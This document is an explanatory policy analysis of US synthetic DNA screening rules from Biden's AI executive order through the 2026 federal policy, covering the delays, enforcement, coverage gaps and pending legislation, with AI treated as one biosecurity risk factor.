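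The Federation proposes a single biosecurity agency with seven design requirements, including oversight of private as well as public research, tests of new rules before full use, and regular updates. AI is one of several technologies in the paper, along with gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a population, and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. The paper suggests that such an agency could have put synthesis screening in place in 18 months. That is a guess, and a new agency would still have faced the industry objections and scientific uncertainty that slowed earlier efforts. But the proposal does show that the case for broad reform depends little on AI.

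AI is more prominent in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a long report from Harvard's Belfer Center. The report starts from the convergence of AI and biology, so if concern about AI narrows people's thinking, the effect should be visible there. Its 22 principal recommendations, and the pages of the supporting chapters, divide roughly as follows.

| Subject | Principal recommendations | Pages |
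|---|---|---|
| Rules and incentives for AI models, biological AI tools and data | 4 | 27 |
| Synthesis screening and laboratory safety | 2 | 6 |
| Detection | 4 | 20 |
| Attribution | 2 | 11 |
| Readiness and response | 4 | 32 |
| Resilience, including research, industry and international work | 6 | 24 |

The line between the AI recommendations and the general ones is approximate, because one of the four AI recommendations also rewards companies for screening DNA orders, and several of the general ones would use AI for defense. Even so, less than a quarter of the pages deal with controls on AI and its data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also ask for nationwide wastewater monitoring, reserve manufacturing capacity, faster clinical trials and a dedicated fund for early warning. Worry about AI led them to recommend much of what pandemic specialists already wanted, though this does not show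 that a government would pay for it.

Efforts to prevent laboratory accidents have had separate political support. The Trump administration has embraced the theory that COVID-19 came from a Chinese laboratory, and in 2026 it published ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which restricts dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties.

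### Which measures are worth having without AI

Supporters can reply that synthesis screening guards against an older risk even if the AI threat is exaggerated. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a serious attack with synthetic DNA if AI gives no help, and let *a* be the extra chance that AI adds. If screening stops a fraction *s* of all such attacks, it lowers the yearly chance by *s*(*p* + *a*). A rule on AI models that stops a fraction *m* of the attacks that AI adds lowers it by *m* × *a*. If *a* is zero, only screening reduces the risk, by *s* × *p*.

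The reply therefore applies to the screening duties in Biden's AI order but not to its AI-specific provisions, such as reports on powerful models and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also doesn't address whether screening should take priority over vaccines or hospitals. Advocates of screening mostly accept this limit. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls mandatory screening the most important step but "just one part of a broader set of required defenses".

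The value of the AI-specific measures therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that large language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. It cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds did significantly better with AI. If that is right, *a* is well above zero and some AI-specific policy is worth paying for.

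The risk from AI is above zero, but its size is still in dispute. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the "ultimate fears are a ways out" and that there was time to prepare. Laboratory work remains a major obstacle for an attacker, although companies are trying to automate it. This uncertainty is a reason to spend a few million dollars a year on testing models, because the results would help the government decide how much more to spend on AI and how much to leave for everything else.

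## What the 2025 rescissions and the 2026 replacement show

Biden gave synthesis screening legal force through an executive order, which the next president could cancel with a signature. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Concern about AI had sped up screening policy, but some of that time was lost if putting screening in an AI order made it more likely to be cancelled.

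Americans for Responsible Innovation came close to this argument in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). It asked Congress to write the funding condition into law because it thought "policy whiplash between administrations" would weaken companies' commercial reasons to build screening systems. That worry applies to any executive policy, whether or not it concerns AI.

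### What the repeal ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with many of Biden's other orders. Some accounts date the repeal to 23 January, when he signed a separate order on AI. In that order he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy.

The repeal ended the president's instructions for research funders to make screening a condition of their grants and for NIST and the Department of Homeland Security to support it. The 2024 Framework was a separate OSTP document, so the repeal did not cancel it, and funders could still have used it in their grant terms. But OSTP had written it because of the AI order, and Mehta and Hopkins say that the repeal "called its standing into question".

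For the next three months, people advising laboratories still treated the Framework as in effect. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* told grantees that from 26 April 2025 they would "likely" have to check that their suppliers complied. The center's guide for sellers, *Providers* (2025), listed the stricter rules due in October 2026.

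NIST and Homeland Security had not finished their parts when the repeal came. NIST had announced a project with a nonprofit research consortium in February 2024, but the AI order required it only to start the work, and under the April 2025 guide, sellers were to apply NIST's standards "where available". Homeland Security was supposed to design stress tests by 26 October 2024, but there is no public sign that it had produced any by January. NIST's work continued without the order, and its project page, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, shows an update in August 2026.

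### What the May order changed

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025, nine days after the Framework's funding terms were due to start. The order is mainly about gain-of-function research and never mentions AI. Trump criticized Biden for lax oversight of such research and for funding life science in China.

The order's only suspensions concern research. Trump told officials to write guidance on immediately ending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in China and other countries with weak oversight, and on suspending other federally funded work of this kind until a new research policy was ready.

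For synthesis screening, Trump gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the Framework, but he did not suspend the existing version. Epstein and colleagues say that the order "countermanded" the funding requirements, whereas ASPR announced only that agencies would revise or replace the Framework. The practical difference was small because Trump told funders to make sure that grantees bought from sellers following "the updated Framework", and no updated version existed for the next eighteen months.

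On paper, Trump asked for more than Biden had. He wanted screening that the government could verify, with penalties for grantees who broke the rules. He also gave OSTP 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy that included screening outside federally funded research, and to propose legislation if the government lacked the powers to do this.

Groups that favored screening took this as support. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which brings together researchers from industry, universities and government, wrote in response to the order that it "strongly supports" the screening goals (EBRC, 2025). *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes more than a decade of movement toward requirements, which the Trump administration "accelerated". That was a fair description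 of the order, but OSTP then missed its deadline by fifteen months. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office was still asking OSTP whether it planned tighter rules and what powers it needed from Congress.

### AI returns as a reason

Within three months of the May order, the administration was again citing AI as a reason for screening. In a short section on biosecurity, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 warns that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. The plan recommends that every institution with federal research funding use only sellers that screen sequences and verify customers, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on sellers' own statements. It also calls for sellers to share information about suspicious customers and for the government to test AI models for national security risks.

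The first two proposals are conventional biosecurity measures, and the first is close to Biden's funding condition but with stronger enforcement. The Trump administration therefore repealed an AI order containing a screening requirement, then recommended a similar requirement in an AI plan six months later.

OSTP replaced the rules on risky research first. On 20 July 2026 it approved the policy on high-risk life science that Trump had ordered in May 2025, according to ASPR. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said the policy rested on three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for doing so. The policy grew out of the dispute over gain-of-function research. It also calls for monitoring dangers from AI, according to Nextgov's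 *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

Reactions to the 2026 policy were mixed. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, said agencies could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

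### How the 2026 Policy works

The White House issued the 2026 Policy on 5 November 2026. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-compliance training organization, describes the policy's purpose as reducing misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA while supporting research and innovation. The policy's legal basis is the May 2025 order, so the requirement no longer depends on an order about AI. AI is still part of the public case for it, as Wang presented the new rules as a response to growing worry that AI would make dangerous pathogens easier to produce.

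Like the Framework, the policy works through grants. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from an "Adherent Supplier". HHS will keep a public list of these suppliers with help from the Department of Agriculture.

To get on the list, a supplier must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener, a service or system that checks the sequence. NIST will write the standards for screeners and verify that each one meets them. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and run tests in which people pose as adversaries. Under the 2024 Framework, suppliers chose their own screening software and vouched for their own compliance.

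Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 Framework called for three years, according to Rutgers University's guidance to its researchers. A verified screener will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, counts this more uniform reporting among the policy's strengths.

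A new benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. For machines already in laboratories, the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but doesn't require them to, as Gronvall pointed out. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad and two colleagues at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, call the policy "a big step". They also say they know of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

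The penalties come from Trump's May 2025 order. Grantees must accept that following the rules is material to the government's decision to pay them. Someone who knowingly breaks them while taking the money could therefore face a fraud case under the False Claims Act. The government may also cut off current funding immediately and bar the offender from life-science grants for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchasing.

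### How much time the change cost

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027. A delay measured to that date is the longest the new schedule allows for each requirement, and some parts may start earlier.

| Requirement | Original date | Final date under the 2026 Policy | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees buy only from compliant sellers | 26 April 2025 | 11 October 2027 | 29½ months |
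| Sellers screen orders down to 50 nucleotides | 13 October 2026 | 11 October 2027 | 12 months |
| Benchtop synthesizers have built-in screening | 13 October 2026 | 11 October 2027 | 12 months |
| Government tests how well screening works | 26 October 2024, for Homeland Security's test design | 11 October 2027, for NIST's tests | 35½ months |
| NIST verifies screeners | None; sellers certified themselves | 11 October 2027 | New requirement |

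Agencies might have missed the original dates under any president. The last two rows also depend on NIST, because sellers can't qualify on time if NIST is late in verifying screeners. NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, who had doubts about that funding, also thought NIST had a lot to do in a short time.

The 29½-month (898-day) delay to the funding condition has three parts. The first 99 days run from the planned start in April 2025 to Trump's August deadline for a replacement. OSTP missed that deadline by 459 days, just over half of the total delay. The phase-in accounts for the remaining 340 days.

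In return, the government gets a stronger rule. Endy considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt also welcomed the policy and expected it to make misuse harder, although he found some of its key terms vague. Whether the improvement was worth the wait depends on how many sellers would have screened carefully under the 2024 Framework without outside checks, which the stress tests might have shown.

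### Who remains outside the rule

About 75 percent of American life-science research is federally funded, so a condition on federal funding does not cover roughly a quarter of it. The share of DNA orders not covered could be quite different, because drug companies are among the largest buyers.

The unscreened share also depends on whether sellers screen their other customers. It falls from 25 percent to 12.5 percent if half of privately funded work buys from companies that screen everyone, and to 5 percent if four-fifths does. Esvelt hopes the policy will push companies to screen everyone, because he worries about skilled people acting alone.

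The 2026 Policy may be weaker here than the Framework, which also covered certified sellers' private customers. According to NTI, suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone under the new policy, "but nothing requires it". The White House wants agencies to apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but there is no means of enforcing this.

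A small gap in coverage can also leave a disproportionate share of the risk. Coverage of 75 percent would cut the risk by 75 percent only if people planning an attack were as likely as other buyers to have federal funding, and if screening caught all of those it covered. Attackers are probably less likely than the average biologist to hold a federal grant. The rule does more to build a market for screening than to control the buyers of most concern.

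Sellers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for safeguards. Large American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, partly because they now compete with firms that skip safeguards.

Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to that market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector, with its own means of enforcement. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). It concerns the security of synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce, so it would cover sales unconnected to grants.

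Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. NTI's specialists want the sponsors to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. The combined bill they propose would cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, and would give the Department of Commerce a year to issue binding rules. NIST would test the screeners, including on sequences designed with AI.

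Companies' support for a universal rule deserves some caution, because large firms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly designed rules could entrench the large firms. They suggest public NIST standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small sellers don't have to build their own systems.

### Did the AI order make screening fragile?

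The repeal did damage by removing the instructions behind the funding condition three months before the condition was due to start, and by ending the mandate for outside stress tests. Trump wanted to get rid of Biden's approach to AI, and the screening duties were in the same document. Nothing suggests that he objected to DNA screening itself.

But a different order would probably not have protected them. The obvious alternative was Biden's 2022 order on biotechnology and biomanufacturing, and Trump revoked that too, on 14 March 2025. Biden's 2024 policy on risky pathogen research is an even better comparison, because it had no connection to the AI order. Trump still told OSTP to revise or replace it, in the same section of the May order that dealt with the Framework. Its replacement was also late, by ten and a half months. Both policies were vulnerable because they were executive policies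 and Trump distrusted Biden's record on biology.

On this evidence, the AI order contributed modestly to the delay, adding about fifteen weeks of uncertainty between the January repeal and the May order. Thin staffing had more to do with the long wait afterward. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to HHS's workforce and budget stalled important biosecurity work, and the White House team was shrinking at the time.

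Supporters of the AI order can reply, with good evidence, that screening survived the order's repeal because it had independent support. Trump repealed the AI order and, 105 days later, included screening in an order that never mentions AI. Republicans and Democrats sponsored bills, sellers asked for rules, and the signatories of the June 2026 open letter said their support didn't depend on any view of AI.

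But this support preserved the goal of screening without keeping a working requirement in place. Grantees may go until October 2027 without a settled federal rule on where to buy DNA, four years after Biden ordered one. The independent support is also hard to separate from concern about AI, because the administration used both arguments. The May order might not have included screening if Biden's AI order had not already produced a Framework to replace.

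The 2026 Policy has the same legal weakness as the Framework, because a future administration can revise it at any time. It also calls for a review at least every four years. The next president takes office in January 2029, about fifteen months after the last requirements are due to take effect. By then sellers will have paid for verified screening and grantees will have changed how they buy, which should make the policy harder to abandon than the Framework, whose funding terms had barely come due. A statute would offer firmer protection because only Congress could repeal it.
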